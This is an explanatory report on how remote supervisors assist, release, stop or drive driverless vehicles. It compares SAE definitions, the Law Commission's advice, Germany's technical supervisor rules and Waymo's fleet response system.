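# Remote technical supervision of driverless vehicles: what a supervisor must be able to see, do and intervene in

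## What remote supervision of a driverless vehicle involves

A remote supervisor watches, advises, authorises, stops or drives a driverless vehicle from somewhere outside it. Companies that run driverless taxis, shuttles and lorries on public roads employ remote supervisors because the vehicles still meet situations that their onboard software cannot resolve alone. Early in 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about these workers, and his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, found that all seven rely on them. Their job titles (agent, specialist, tactician) and powers differ between companies, but "remote supervisor" is the general term.

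### What the vehicle does by itself

An automated driving system (ADS) is the onboard hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver. It performs the dynamic driving task, which means steering, braking and accelerating from moment to moment, watching the road, and recognising and responding to what is there. The task does not include choosing the destination or the route. These terms come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard published by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. Most people in the field cite the standard by its number, J3016.

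The standard sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). For remote supervision, the important change is from Level 3 to Level 4. According to the table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a Level 3 ADS performs the whole dynamic driving task, but a person must stay ready to take over when the system requests it or fails. A Level 4 system cannot rely on such a person. It drives within set limits, called its operational design domain, which may cover place, road type, speed or weather. When it reaches those limits, or when something on board breaks, it must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition by itself. *Remote Driving* (2023), advice to the British government from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision when a trip cannot or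 should not continue.

In principle, safety at Level 4 does not depend on a remote supervisor. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote on behalf of Aurora, a developer of driverless lorries, that if no specialist answers a lorry's request for help, the lorry should still carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. The supervisor's role is to get the trip moving again. AVSC (2023), a best practice from an industry group called the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, uses "triggers" to mean the conditions, beyond what the ADS can handle, in which a vehicle can request this help. However, a stopped vehicle blocks the road, and if it has stopped in its lane, another driver may run into the back of it. A quick and correct answer from the supervisor shortens the obstruction, even where the supervisor has no duty to prevent a crash.

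### Six tasks and one stopped lorry

Suppose a driverless car on a two-way street comes up behind a lorry that has stopped to unload. The car can get past only by crossing the solid line in the middle of the road, which the traffic rules forbid, so the ADS stops it a few metres behind the lorry. A control-room supervisor's power to resolve this can range from almost none to complete.

A supervisor with the least control only watches the vehicle. For example, a map of the fleet may show that a car has stood still for two minutes, and the cameras show why. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorovic, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) lists this remote monitoring as a separate category, with very limited means of intervening. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) instead treats monitoring as part of the other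 tasks, because nobody can monitor well without knowing what to look for and what to do about it.

The supervisor may also answer a question when the ADS cannot classify the lorry as parked or as the last vehicle in a queue at a red light. The supervisor sees hazard lights and a man with a pallet truck, and selects "parked". J3016 gives a similar example, repeated by the Law Commission, in which an object in the lane appears too large to drive over, but a person looking through the cameras recognises it as an empty bag.

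If the car generates no route of its own, the supervisor can propose a path, for instance by clicking a few points on the screen that lead past the lorry and back into the lane. Software joins the points into a line, and the ADS checks the line against what its sensors detect, follows it and sets the speed. Motional, a robotaxi company, said in its letter to Senator Markey that an agent may suggest two successive lane changes to get a car out of a blocked pick-up area.

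In a manoeuvre release, by contrast, the ADS has already computed a path and needs only the supervisor's permission to follow it, for example because it crosses a solid line. This decision carries more weight than sketching a path on an open road, because it lifts a restriction that the ADS would otherwise have kept. Assistants at the shuttle company May Mobility approve choices that take a vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour, and German law gives the power of release to a designated technical supervisor.

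When the car is halfway past the lorry, an ambulance comes the other way and the supervisor orders the car to stop. The ADS still does the braking, but timing now matters, because an order that arrives a second late leaves the car standing in the oncoming lane. Finally, the supervisor may take over the steering and pedals from the ADS and drive the car past the lorry over the wireless link. Six of the seven companies told Senator Markey that their staff do not drive vehicles remotely. Tesla permits it as a last resort at low speed.

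Within this range, J3016 distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. Remote assistance means giving the vehicle information or advice, in response to some event, so that it can continue its trip while the ADS keeps driving. Remote driving means performing some or all of the dynamic driving task in real time. Shi and colleagues separate the two by the stage at which the person's input enters the system. An ADS first senses (builds a model of its surroundings), then plans (selects an action, a path and a speed), then acts (operates the steering, throttle and brakes). The person is assisting if their input enters at the sensing or planning stage, and driving if it goes straight to the controllers or actuators. The distinction does not depend on the equipment, so a supervisor could turn a steering wheel to show how they would go round the lorry and still be assisting, as long as the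 software treats the movement as a hint about the scene.

The test is clear on a system diagram but harder to apply in a control room, because an inspector watching the supervisor cannot see where the signal goes. Respondents to the Law Commission's consultation raised other problems. Oxbotica, a British developer of automated driving software, pointed out that modern cars also have electronics between the pedal and the brake, so even a driver in the seat only "advises" the machine. The transport research organisation TRL observed that if a vehicle's minimal risk manoeuvre is simply an emergency stop, advising that manoeuvre looks much like braking. The Law Commission accepted that the boundary is a matter of fact and degree for a court, and proposed to put assistance and driving under the same licensed operator so that less would depend on where the boundary falls.

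Ordering a stop is the task that fits least well into the categories of remote assistance and remote driving. Some researchers call it "remote intervention" and separate it from both, whereas Shi and colleagues count a supervisor's decision to deactivate a defective vehicle as assistance. International rule-makers have not agreed on terms either. A 2026 United Nations regulatory text refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only one, remote termination, according to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. A companion entry, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, records a proposal to treat "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" as synonyms, made after the working group failed to agree on definitions.

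### What changes when the person leaves the vehicle

Before a company runs vehicles empty, it normally tests them with a safety driver, a person on board who watches the road and can take over at once. Moving that person to a control room changes the job as well as its location.

A safety driver in the car gets physical cues that a remote supervisor loses. Examples collected by the Law Commission include the slight looseness in the steering on ice or oil, the push of a side wind, the sensation of acceleration and the smell of an engine fire. Most remote drivers work largely from video, with some sound, and it is hard to judge depth from a flat picture. In the lorry example, the remote supervisor must judge from a screen how far away the oncoming traffic is. Adding more displays is not a simple solution, because they add to the load on the network and can overwhelm the person with information.

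Video also takes time to reach the supervisor, and the response takes time to travel back. This delay, called latency, is a fraction of a second on a good connection. Variation in the delay can harm driving more than a steady lag of known length, according to research that the Law Commission cites. The link may also fail altogether. If the supervisor is only advising, the ADS is still driving and can pull over, but a failure during remote driving leaves the vehicle without a driver. One British company, Trilvee, proposed that its vehicles should then switch on the hazard lights, brake firmly and hold their course, but the Law Commission noted that a car doing this on a bend could end up facing oncoming traffic. The RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, concluded that a remotely driven vehicle would in effect need an ADS to handle such failures.

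Because remote supervisors cannot get hurt, they may have to resist the impression that they are playing a video game. Several organisations raised this with the Law Commission as a concern about the future, but gave no measurements of how often it happens. After a collision, the supervisor cannot give first aid and may struggle to calm an injured person through a loudspeaker.

Unlike a safety driver, who has been in one vehicle since the trip began, a remote supervisor may have other vehicles waiting and often joins without having seen what led to the request. In Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, Ryan McNamara, the robotaxi company's head of operations, described agents who handle one request, typically for several seconds, and then return to a general pool to await another car. An agent who receives the lorry scene this way did not see the lorry pull up, and has to work out what happened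 in the preceding minute from the display or guess.

### Watching the road or waiting for a request

Supervision can mean watching a vehicle throughout its trip or waiting until a vehicle asks for help. The companies say their staff do the second. Waymo's agents, in McNamara's words, "do not continuously monitor a vehicle or set of vehicles". Tesla's operators monitor a queue of help requests. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says its staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a request arrives. "Monitor" can therefore mean anything from glancing at a fleet map to watching the road continuously for hazards.

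Under the Law Commission's definition, a person who monitors the driving environment "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention" is a driver, even if they never touch a control, and their failure to intervene might amount to careless or dangerous driving. Someone who looks at the same screen to plan routes or check on passengers is not a driver. The Commission's summary of its advice (2023) treats a remote person who watches for hazards, ready to brake, as driving even while the automation steers. BSI, the British standards body, adopted the idea within months. Its April 2023 vocabulary, BSI (2023), includes such monitoring in the definition of remote driving, which the March 2022 edition did not, and excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance. So a company whose staff must watch the road employs drivers, and its vehicle does not drive itself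 in the Law Commission's sense, whereas staff who wait for questions are assistants. The distinction also affects staffing costs, because one person can be on call for far more vehicles than they can watch.

However, waiting for requests works only if the vehicle sends one when it should. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, argues in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that frequent calls for help are an economic problem, not a danger, and that the danger is a vehicle that should have called but is instead "driving confused without realizing it". If the ADS misreads the solid line as a broken one and pulls out past the lorry, it sends no request, so no supervisor checks the decision. A company cannot use its log of requests to show that such errors are rare, because they produce no requests.

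Shi and colleagues take a position between the two. They hold that the supervisor may release a manoeuvre and look away while the vehicle stays within the limits of its ADS, but must watch continuously once the supervisor's input takes the vehicle beyond those limits. Their example is a person who declares an area drivable although the ADS had detected an object there. The ADS may then disregard the object and can no longer reliably avoid a collision. Requiring the supervisor to watch when human input has weakened the ADS's protection seems right. However, the definitions conflict over a supervisor who watches the car past the lorry, ready to halt it. Shi and colleagues still class this person as an assistant because the ADS operates the controls, whereas the Law Commission's test would probably make them a driver.

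### What to ask of any system

The words "remote assistance" therefore say little about what a particular supervisor contributes. It takes five questions to find out.

- What does the person see? A camera view that stops at the lorry's tailgate cannot support a decision to cross the line.
- What can the person do? Someone with the power to release a manoeuvre but no power to stop it can start the car past the lorry and then only look on.
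- How quickly does the answer arrive? The response time includes the latency, the wait for a free supervisor and the time that person needs to think. A few seconds cost little while the car is stationary and a great deal once it is in the oncoming lane.
- For how many vehicles is the person responsible? The answer depends partly on how often vehicles need help, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that all seven companies refused to disclose that figure.
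- Who has the last word when person and machine disagree? All seven companies told the senator that the ADS would disregard dangerous advice. His office doubts it, because federal investigators found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it wrong information.

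## Germany's technical supervisor: powers and duties set out in law

In Germany, a company may run a driverless vehicle in regular service only if a technical supervisor (Technische Aufsicht) can deactivate it and approve manoeuvres for it at any time. The supervisor must be a natural person, not a company or software. The role dates from the *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), known as the Act on Autonomous Driving, which the federal parliament (Bundestag) passed on 20 May 2021. Germany and France were the first countries in Europe to pass laws for Level 4, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) by the parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages.

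The supervisor's powers and duties are in sections 1d to 1g of the Road Traffic Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), or StVG. The details are in an ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), or AFGBV, in force since 1 July 2022. Together they divide responsibility among the manufacturer, the supervisor and the keeper (Halter), the person or company that runs the vehicle. The keeper defines the operating area, the public roads on which the vehicle may drive by itself, and needs an authority's approval for it.

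The Bundestag's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), dated 12 May 2026, amended both texts. Much of it concerns digital driving licences and parking, and in the AFGBV it changed only section 16, on testing. Testing permits used to be for vehicles used to try out "vehicle systems or parts and their stages of development". They are now for any vehicle used to test or develop automated or autonomous driving functions. The act also rewrote the list of rules from which the Federal Motor Transport Authority (Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt) may exempt a test vehicle. It did not change the supervisor's qualifications, the keeper's duties or the technical requirements in Annex 1.

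The core of the Act has also been stable. The duties of the vehicle and the supervisor have the same wording in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's text of November 2023. One change since then is that vehicles, which previously needed a German operating permit, may now qualify through a European type approval instead.

### The car stops and proposes a way past

Section 1e(2) of the StVG lists ten things the vehicle's equipment must be able to do, and most of them involve the supervisor. The example of the stopped lorry shows how these functions work together.

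Because the car could pass the lorry only by breaking the rule on solid lines, it must put itself into a minimal risk condition. The Act defines this as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on, triggered by either the vehicle or the supervisor. A car waiting behind a lorry is therefore in the same legal condition as a car with a failed sensor, and most of the duties that go with that condition apply to the waiting car too.

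The car must next propose possible manoeuvres, such as crossing the line to pass the lorry and then returning to the lane. It must also signal visibly, audibly or in some other perceptible way that it needs a release, and send data good enough for the supervisor to judge the situation and decide. The Act does not prescribe camera angles, picture quality or map display.

Section 1e(3) covers other impairments that leave the equipment unable to cope alone. Suppose the lorry's crew have put cones around it and the car finds no path to propose. The equipment still meets the legal standard if the car can ask for a manoeuvre "with sufficient time in reserve", the supervisor can specify one, and the car carries it out by itself. The Act does not define this time in seconds. The omission matters little if the car is already stationary, but more if it is still moving towards the obstacle, since a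 request that comes too late leaves the supervisor no time to understand the scene.

In both cases the ADS keeps driving, so the supervisor is providing remote assistance as J3016 defines it. Driving a vehicle from a control room falls under a separate ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025).

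### When the supervisor must release the car

Under section 1f(2) of the StVG, the supervisor must assess a manoeuvre and release it as soon as the vehicle has indicated it, the vehicle's data allow a judgement, and carrying it out would not endanger road safety. A supervisor who can see that the road past the lorry is clear therefore may not leave the car standing until the lorry drives off, but has no duty to release the car if the oncoming lane is out of view.

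Sections 1d to 1g set only one standard for this decision, road safety. They do not list which traffic rules a supervisor may set aside, and they do not distinguish between a solid line beside an unloading lorry and, for example, a traffic light stuck on red. The supervisor has to weigh each case, which is more responsibility than the word "release" suggests, because the car has stopped so that the supervisor can make this choice.

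Because the car is in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must also contact its occupants without delay and take the measures needed to keep traffic safe. If a passenger is on board, the supervisor therefore has to talk to them as well as decide what to do about the lorry. A German supervisor who followed the law exactly would usually need longer than the several seconds that Waymo reports for its agents.

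The remaining duties concern the state of the vehicle. The supervisor must evaluate the signals the equipment sends about its condition, take any safety measures that follow from them, and deactivate the driving function without delay when the vehicle indicates that this is necessary.

### The car's duty to refuse

The vehicle must check any manoeuvre that the supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger road users or bystanders, the vehicle must not carry it out and must enter a minimal risk condition instead. Annex 1 to the AFGBV extends this to manoeuvres that the vehicle proposed. In both cases, the ADS remains responsible for evaluating the traffic at that moment and carrying out the manoeuvre only if it is safe. For example, if the supervisor releases the path past the lorry and a cyclist appears in the oncoming lane two seconds later, the car must stay where it is.

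German law thus requires that the vehicle not carry out a supervisor's instruction to proceed if it detects a danger. The American companies say their vehicles do the same, but in Germany this is a condition of approval, and the manufacturer must declare to the Federal Motor Transport Authority that the vehicle meets it.

The car need not refuse a release merely because it would break a traffic rule, since permitting a breach is often the purpose of the release. More importantly, the car can refuse only because of something it has detected. If it overlooks a cyclist, the supervisor's view through the cameras is the only protection left. The two checks work best when done independently. If a supervisor releases quickly and trusts the car to catch any mistake, only the car's check remains.

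### Stopping a car that is already moving

The supervisor and the people in the vehicle can each deactivate the driving function at any time. The vehicle must then bring itself to a minimal risk condition.

When the supervisor deactivates the driving function, the car must still find the safest possible place to stop, so it may not stop at once. If an ambulance approaches while the car is halfway past the lorry, the car may finish passing and stop in its own lane, which would obstruct the ambulance less than a halt in the middle of the road. But if the supervisor has seen a child whom the car has not recognised, the extra metres the car travels before stopping could endanger the child. The Act does not provide for a separate command to halt on the spot.

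The supervisor may deactivate the vehicle at any time, but the specific duty to do so arises only when the vehicle indicates the need. If the vehicle misinterprets a situation and sends no signal, which is the danger Koopman described, this duty does not arise. A supervisor who happens to notice the error can step in, but is not required to watch for it.

All of these commands depend on the radio link. The vehicle must maintain a link that is "sufficiently stable" and protected against unauthorised access, and must go into a minimal risk condition if the link breaks or an intruder gets into it. Annex 1 to the AFGBV also requires the manufacturer to encrypt the connection using open and established standards, such as TLS 1.3, a protocol that also secures websites. For cybersecurity in general, the annex refers to UN Regulation No. 155.

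Annex 1 sets no maximum latency, although it sets numerical limits elsewhere. When another vehicle cuts in, for instance, the calculation of whether the ADS should avoid a collision allows it 0.1 seconds to start braking. When the car turns or crosses, traffic with priority must stay more than three seconds away from the point of collision. The only limit on how long the supervisor's command may take to arrive is the phrase "sufficiently stable". Section 1g of the Act requires the keeper to record latency, available bandwidth, manoeuvre releases and commands from outside whenever the supervisor intervenes, an accident or near-accident happens, the vehicle makes an unplanned lane change, or operations are disrupted. An investigator can therefore establish how slow the link was, but has no statutory figure to compare it with.

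If the link to the supervisor breaks, the car stops and the supervisor must contact the passengers without delay, even though the normal channel to them may also have failed. Annex 1 allows a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals to leave the minimal risk condition only if the supervisor initiates it. To follow these rules reliably, a keeper needs a second way of reaching passengers and somebody who can travel to the car.

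### Getting the car moving again

Under section 14(3) of the AFGBV, the supervisor must investigate what triggered a minimal risk condition and whether it was necessary, and document the result, before ending it. For the lorry, this might take a glance at the pictures and a short entry such as "lorry unloading, solid line, stop justified". The ordinance makes no exception for simple cases. If many such stops turn out to have been unnecessary, that will be visible in the records, but it might not be in a count of answered requests.

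If the vehicle has a defect, it must brake from its normal speed and then use an emergency driving function to reach its stopping place at walking pace with its hazard lights on. After that, the supervisor must take over the driving manually and may not release the vehicle to drive itself until the defect is permanently repaired.

German supervision can be remote, but recovering a defective vehicle requires a person near it or inside it. Under Annex 1, a person outside the vehicle may steer it only at walking pace, with a remote control, from no more than six metres away in a straight line. The manufacturer must enforce this distance by technical means. Anyone driving the vehicle manually at a higher speed must sit inside, and the vehicle must have a seat for them.

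If the stopped car endangers traffic, someone must remove it from the road without delay, so the keeper must be able to send a recovery vehicle at short notice. The supervisor investigates afterwards, using the stored data. This order makes sense because investigating first could keep a tram line or fire engine blocked for longer.

### Who may hold the post

Section 14(1) of the AFGBV requires the supervisor to have a degree or be a state-certified technician (a German vocational qualification) in mechanical, automotive, electrical, aerospace or aircraft engineering. The supervisor must also have completed the manufacturer's training for the vehicle and hold a driving licence of the matching class, so a person who supervises a driverless bus needs a bus licence.

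The ordinance also requires technical supervisors to be reliable. To assess this, the authority checks a certificate of conduct and extracts from the registers of driving licences and of fitness to drive. A candidate with more than three penalty points does not count as reliable.

A keeper who meets these conditions can act as supervisor. Otherwise, the keeper must appoint someone who does. In either case, the keeper must provide suitable rooms and computer systems. With the keeper's consent, the supervisor may use helpers, who need no degree but must have at least three years' professional experience in transport or the motor trade. Helpers must train with the manufacturer at least once a year and pass a practical test that includes simulated malfunctions. Those who release manoeuvres or drive the vehicle manually also need a matching driving licence.

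A keeper can therefore build a team in which experienced drivers or mechanics respond when a lorry needs help, while an engineer remains responsible overall. This makes the degree requirement much less restrictive. Oddly, the yearly training and the practical test are in the paragraph on helpers, while the paragraph on the supervisor mentions only a completed course. Read literally, the ordinance requires a yearly test of the helper's skill in handling a malfunction but does not require the engineer to be tested again.

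An engineering degree helps a technical supervisor interpret status signals, decide whether a fault is serious and investigate why a car has stopped, but it is little indication of whether the supervisor can judge from a screen how fast an oncoming van is approaching. For that judgement, the ordinance relies on the driving licence and the manufacturer's training, and it does not specify how much practice with remote images that training must include.

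### Watching all the time, and watching several vehicles

The technical supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle constantly in regular operation. Section 1e(2) of the StVG describes a vehicle that can perform the driving task in its operating area without a driver intervening or the supervisor permanently monitoring the journey. Under Annex 1 to the AFGBV, the vehicle should interact with the supervisor only in exceptional situations. In the British Law Commission's terms, the German supervisor waits for requests and is not a driver.

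To get a testing permit under section 16, by contrast, the keeper must show how somebody will monitor the vehicle permanently. For an autonomous driving function, that person must be a technical supervisor on site, and it must be possible to deactivate the system at any time and to override it on the spot. The ordinance uses the words "on site" rather than "in the vehicle". A safety driver in the front seat clearly meets this requirement. Someone in a car behind might also meet it, depending on whether they could override the system from there.

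| | Regular operation | Testing under section 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the supervisor | May be remote | On site |
| Monitoring | On request or signal | Permanent |
| Power over the vehicle | Release manoeuvres, deactivate | Deactivate, and override on the spot |
| Permission | Operating permit or type approval, approved operating area, registration | Testing permit, normally for up to four years, with two-year extensions |

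Under the 2026 amendment, the Federal Motor Transport Authority may exempt a test vehicle from the technical requirements of section 1e of the Act and from everything in the ordinance except section 15, on data, and section 16 itself. The authority could thus waive section 14's degree requirement for a test, but not the rule that the supervisor must be on site. While the technology is unproven, the supervisor's presence and ability to override therefore take priority over formal qualifications.

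The authority that approves an operating area can at first impose a temporary ban on carrying passengers or goods, which adds a stage between testing and full service. During this stage, an operator could supervise empty vehicles remotely and find out how often they stop.

The rules do not specify how many vehicles one supervisor may look after. The Act defines the supervisor in relation to a single vehicle ("this vehicle"), but neither its sections 1d to 1g nor the ordinance's section on supervisors forbids one person from supervising several. The definition does not rule this out either, since nobody has to watch a journey throughout.

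The availability requirement limits how many vehicles one supervisor can oversee. When applying for an operating area, the keeper must prove that deactivation and manoeuvre release are possible there "at all times". If this is no longer so, the authority must revoke the approval. The duties to contact passengers and to deactivate without delay also limit the number. A keeper may assign ten cars or fifty to one supervisor, but must be able to show that any of them can still be stopped while the supervisor is speaking to a passenger in another. The ordinance does not specify how to prove this, so much depends on how strict each authority is.

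### Who pays when the supervisor makes a mistake

Suppose the supervisor releases the car although a van is approaching, the car fails to detect the van, and the two collide. The injured van driver can claim from the car's keeper, who is liable for damage from the operation of the vehicle regardless of fault. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste mention one exception, force majeure, and say that it does not normally cover a technical defect or a mistake by the automation. The van driver can also claim directly from the keeper's insurer, without first establishing whose error it was.

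The supervisor's liability is narrower than a driver's. After an accident, German law presumes that a driver was at fault unless the driver proves otherwise. This presumption does not extend to the technical supervisor, who is liable under general tort law for a negligent or intentional breach of the duties in section 1f(2). A claimant would have to show, for example, that the data did not allow a proper judgement and that the supervisor released the car anyway. Claimants can demand the stored data they need to pursue their claim from the vehicle's keeper.

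One objection to this arrangement is that it is lenient towards the one human being who took the decision. In its defence, the victim does not depend on the supervisor for compensation, and a presumption of fault would be harsh on someone who has only a few pictures to go on and no obligation to watch the road. The point about harshness is convincing for errors that the car never reported. It is weaker for a manoeuvre release, because the supervisor has examined the scene and chosen to let the car go when it could have waited.

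The research service considers victims well protected. It sees greater difficulty in dividing the cost between insurers and manufacturers, and in making the national rules fit with new European law on artificial intelligence. If the car should have refused the manoeuvre and did not, the insurer that has paid the van driver will want to recover the money from the manufacturer. The manufacturer will respond that the supervisor released the manoeuvre. Both the supervisor and the vehicle were required to prevent the collision, and sections 1d to 1g contain no formula for sharing the blame.

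### Criticism and experience so far

The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) aimed to move automated and autonomous systems into regular operation. Five years later this has hardly happened. The digital industry association Bitkom calls the AFGBV a milestone for the regulation of autonomous vehicles worldwide, but complains in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that the transition from testing to regular operation has stalled while other countries move much faster. It wants politicians to keep the framework but make it more practical and cheaper to comply with.

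Volkswagen's *Unterstützung der Verordnung zum Gesetz zum autonomen Fahren* (2024), an entry in the parliament's lobby register, asks for uniform procedures for approving operating areas, lower qualifications for maintenance staff and fewer overlapping inspections. The request on qualifications does not concern the technical supervisor. Section 13 requires maintenance and inspection staff to be master mechanics, or engineers or technicians with at least three years in the motor trade. They must carry out an extended check every day, beginning with a test drive, and a complete inspection every 90 days. The vehicle must also pass the general roadworthiness test every six months.

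When parliament considered the ordinance in the spring of 2026, it eased the conditions for testing but left these requirements unchanged. This is at best an indirect reply to the critics, because it makes trials easier to start but does not make regular service cheaper.

The supervisor rules are probably not the main obstacle to deployment. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste conclude from studies and industry statements that the biggest problem is the lack of internationally harmonised regulations and technical standards, without which manufacturers cannot sell enough vehicles outside Germany. European type approval for Level 4 vehicles is so far available only for small series of up to 1,500 a year. Some German manufacturers plan to launch robotaxis in Germany in 2026, and many cities are testing Level 4 vehicles in public transport, but as of May 2026 nobody had introduced such systems on a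 significant scale.

The trials cannot fill the gap in experience with remote supervision. Under a testing permit the supervisor is on site, watches permanently and can override the vehicle, so a trial without incidents is little evidence of how the same vehicle would perform when a supervisor in a control room has to understand the scene from the data the vehicle sends. The most useful by-product may be the figures on manoeuvre releases, which would give a first indication of how often a German supervisor would have to deal with something like the stopped lorry. When keepers apply for a permit, they have to plan for supplying the number and timing of these releases, and the Federal Motor Transport Authority may collect the figures.

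## Waymo's remote assistance: advice given when the car asks

Waymo's remote supervisors advise a car only after it sends a request, and the car may reject their advice. The company calls them remote assistance agents or fleet response agents. Waymo designed this arrangement itself, whereas German law defines what a technical supervisor must be able to do. Most of what the public knows about the arrangement comes from the company. The two fullest accounts are Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), an explanation with videos, and the letter that Ryan McNamara, the head of operations, sent to Senator Markey on 17 February 2026.

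### One request from start to finish

In Waymo's example from 2024, a car comes to a construction site where the cones are in an unusual pattern. They seem to close or shift a lane, but the ADS cannot determine which lane. It sends a request, which software assigns to an available agent certified for that type of question. Each agent's account gives access only to the tools that agent has qualified to use.

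The agent sees live video from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional drawing of what the car has detected around it. The agent can also rewind the video, which partly makes up for not having watched the car approach. Meanwhile the ADS is still driving the car, which may continue or stop depending on what its sensors detect, and the ADS keeps working on the question it sent.

In the simplest case, the agent answers that the cones close the right-hand lane, and the ADS plans accordingly. If an answer is not enough, the agent can ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complicated scenes, propose a path. The ADS checks the proposal against current traffic. McNamara described a video in which a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter it. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make space, the agent proposes that it rejoin the road, and it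 does.

McNamara put the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds", including transmission and the agent's thinking time. Markey had also asked for the worst case, which McNamara did not give. Some cars could wait for minutes even if the average is a few seconds. After the agent answers, the system logs the exchange. If a stopped car cannot resume driving even with advice, Waymo sends roadside staff to retrieve it manually.

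### Requests that the car resolves first

According to McNamara, the car resolves the "vast majority" of its requests before an agent has answered, because the ADS asks early. It sometimes asks as an extra safeguard even when it could confidently proceed. In the few seconds before the answer arrives, a lorry blocking the lane may drive off, or the car may get a better view of traffic cones. The car then continues without waiting for the answer.

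It is therefore easy to confuse the number of requests the cars send, the number of answers agents give, and the number of answers that change what a car does. McNamara argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well the ADS drives. If his description of the process is accurate, he is right, because a company could reduce that number by programming its cars to request help less often, without making them safer. However, Markey had also asked for the proportion of sessions in which human input altered the driving plan. Waymo withheld that figure too, although it would have met McNamara's objection.

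"Resolved" is also weak evidence that the car was right. A car that wrongly concludes that the cones close the left-hand lane and drives on has still resolved its request. McNamara did not explain how Waymo checks the decisions cars make while a request is still open.

### From cabin checks to collisions

The easiest requests don't involve driving. For example, an agent may look into the cabin to see whether anybody is still inside or whether the car needs cleaning. Questions about the road are harder, and path proposals are harder still. In a later filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo disclosed that a car may also ask an agent to confirm that it can safely cross when a traffic light has gone dark.

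A separate Event Response Team of Waymo's most senior agents, all based in the United States, handles collisions and contact with the police. Its members talk to officers and passengers, arrange towing, and collect the photographs, police reports and sensor logs that Waymo needs for its reports to regulators. After a collision, the ADS should pull over whether or not a person confirms the impact, so the car has already reacted when the team starts work.

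*Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (Axios, 2026) describes how a police officer moved a Waymo car at an emergency scene. He needed about 30 seconds to get into the car. He then spent nearly a minute switching off the ADS and driving the car into a nearby parking garage, in contact with Waymo, whose remote staff could guide him. Waymo said the whole episode took less than three minutes.

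Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road, a specially trained member of the Event Response Team can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, for a short distance and at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. McNamara wrote in February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training.

He did not count this as remote driving. By Shi and colleagues' test, he is right if the command goes to the planning software and not directly to the controls. McNamara wrote that the ADS can refuse any guidance it finds unsafe, but did not say how it checks the path during this manoeuvre. With this tool, the steering angle is fixed and a person decides when the car sets off, so the ADS has much less to work out than when it asks about cones.

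McNamara's letter does not mention any command that would let an agent stop a moving car. A German technical supervisor must always be able to stop the vehicle. Waymo's design relies on the ADS to stop when necessary, and an agent who has just given a wrong answer may have no quick way to withdraw it.

### Who the agents are

Waymo's statement *Advice, not control* (2026), published on the day of McNamara's letter, says that about 70 agents, including the Event Response Team, are on duty worldwide at any one time. Waymo then had about 3,000 cars in six American cities. These figures are probably out of date, because by August the company was deploying cars to 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

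About half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines, where Waymo oversees them through contractors. If one site fails, the system passes its work to another.

Applicants need a driving licence, a clean driving record of at least five years and a clear criminal record check. They must also pass a drug test and tests of colour vision and spatial recognition. Those in the Philippines need a licence valid there and upper-intermediate English (B2 on the European scale). Every three months, Waymo tests a random 45% of agents for drugs and alcohol. If the draws are independent, about one agent in eleven would go a year without a random test.

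Agents train through lectures on the ADS, shadowing, simulations built from recorded events and supervised work with the live tools, then take a test for each type of request. They recertify every six months. An agent who makes a mistake loses the certificate immediately and must retrain before returning to live requests. This schedule is nominally more frequent than the yearly training of German helpers, but Germany puts an engineer in charge, and McNamara listed no such qualification.

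Waymo measures agents by correctness and handling time. These can conflict because an agent who rewinds the pictures to check a detail takes longer to answer. McNamara did not say how Waymo weighs the two.

### The AVSC best practice and the audit

In 2025 TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, audited Waymo's remote assistance programme against the best practice that the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium had published two years earlier. AutoVision News describes a process in which the vehicle collects data, a trigger prompts a request, and the assistant responds. In the best practice's main example, temporary lines at roadworks lead onto the shoulder, where the car may not normally drive. The assistant looks at the data and confirms that the car may follow the lines.

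The best practice also excludes several jobs from remote assistance, including remote driving, dispatching, monitoring and customer support. It treats assistance as not critical to safety, so assistants have no duty to notice a danger and intervene. AVSC makes suggestions about training and lists data that a vehicle might send, but describes the list as incomplete.

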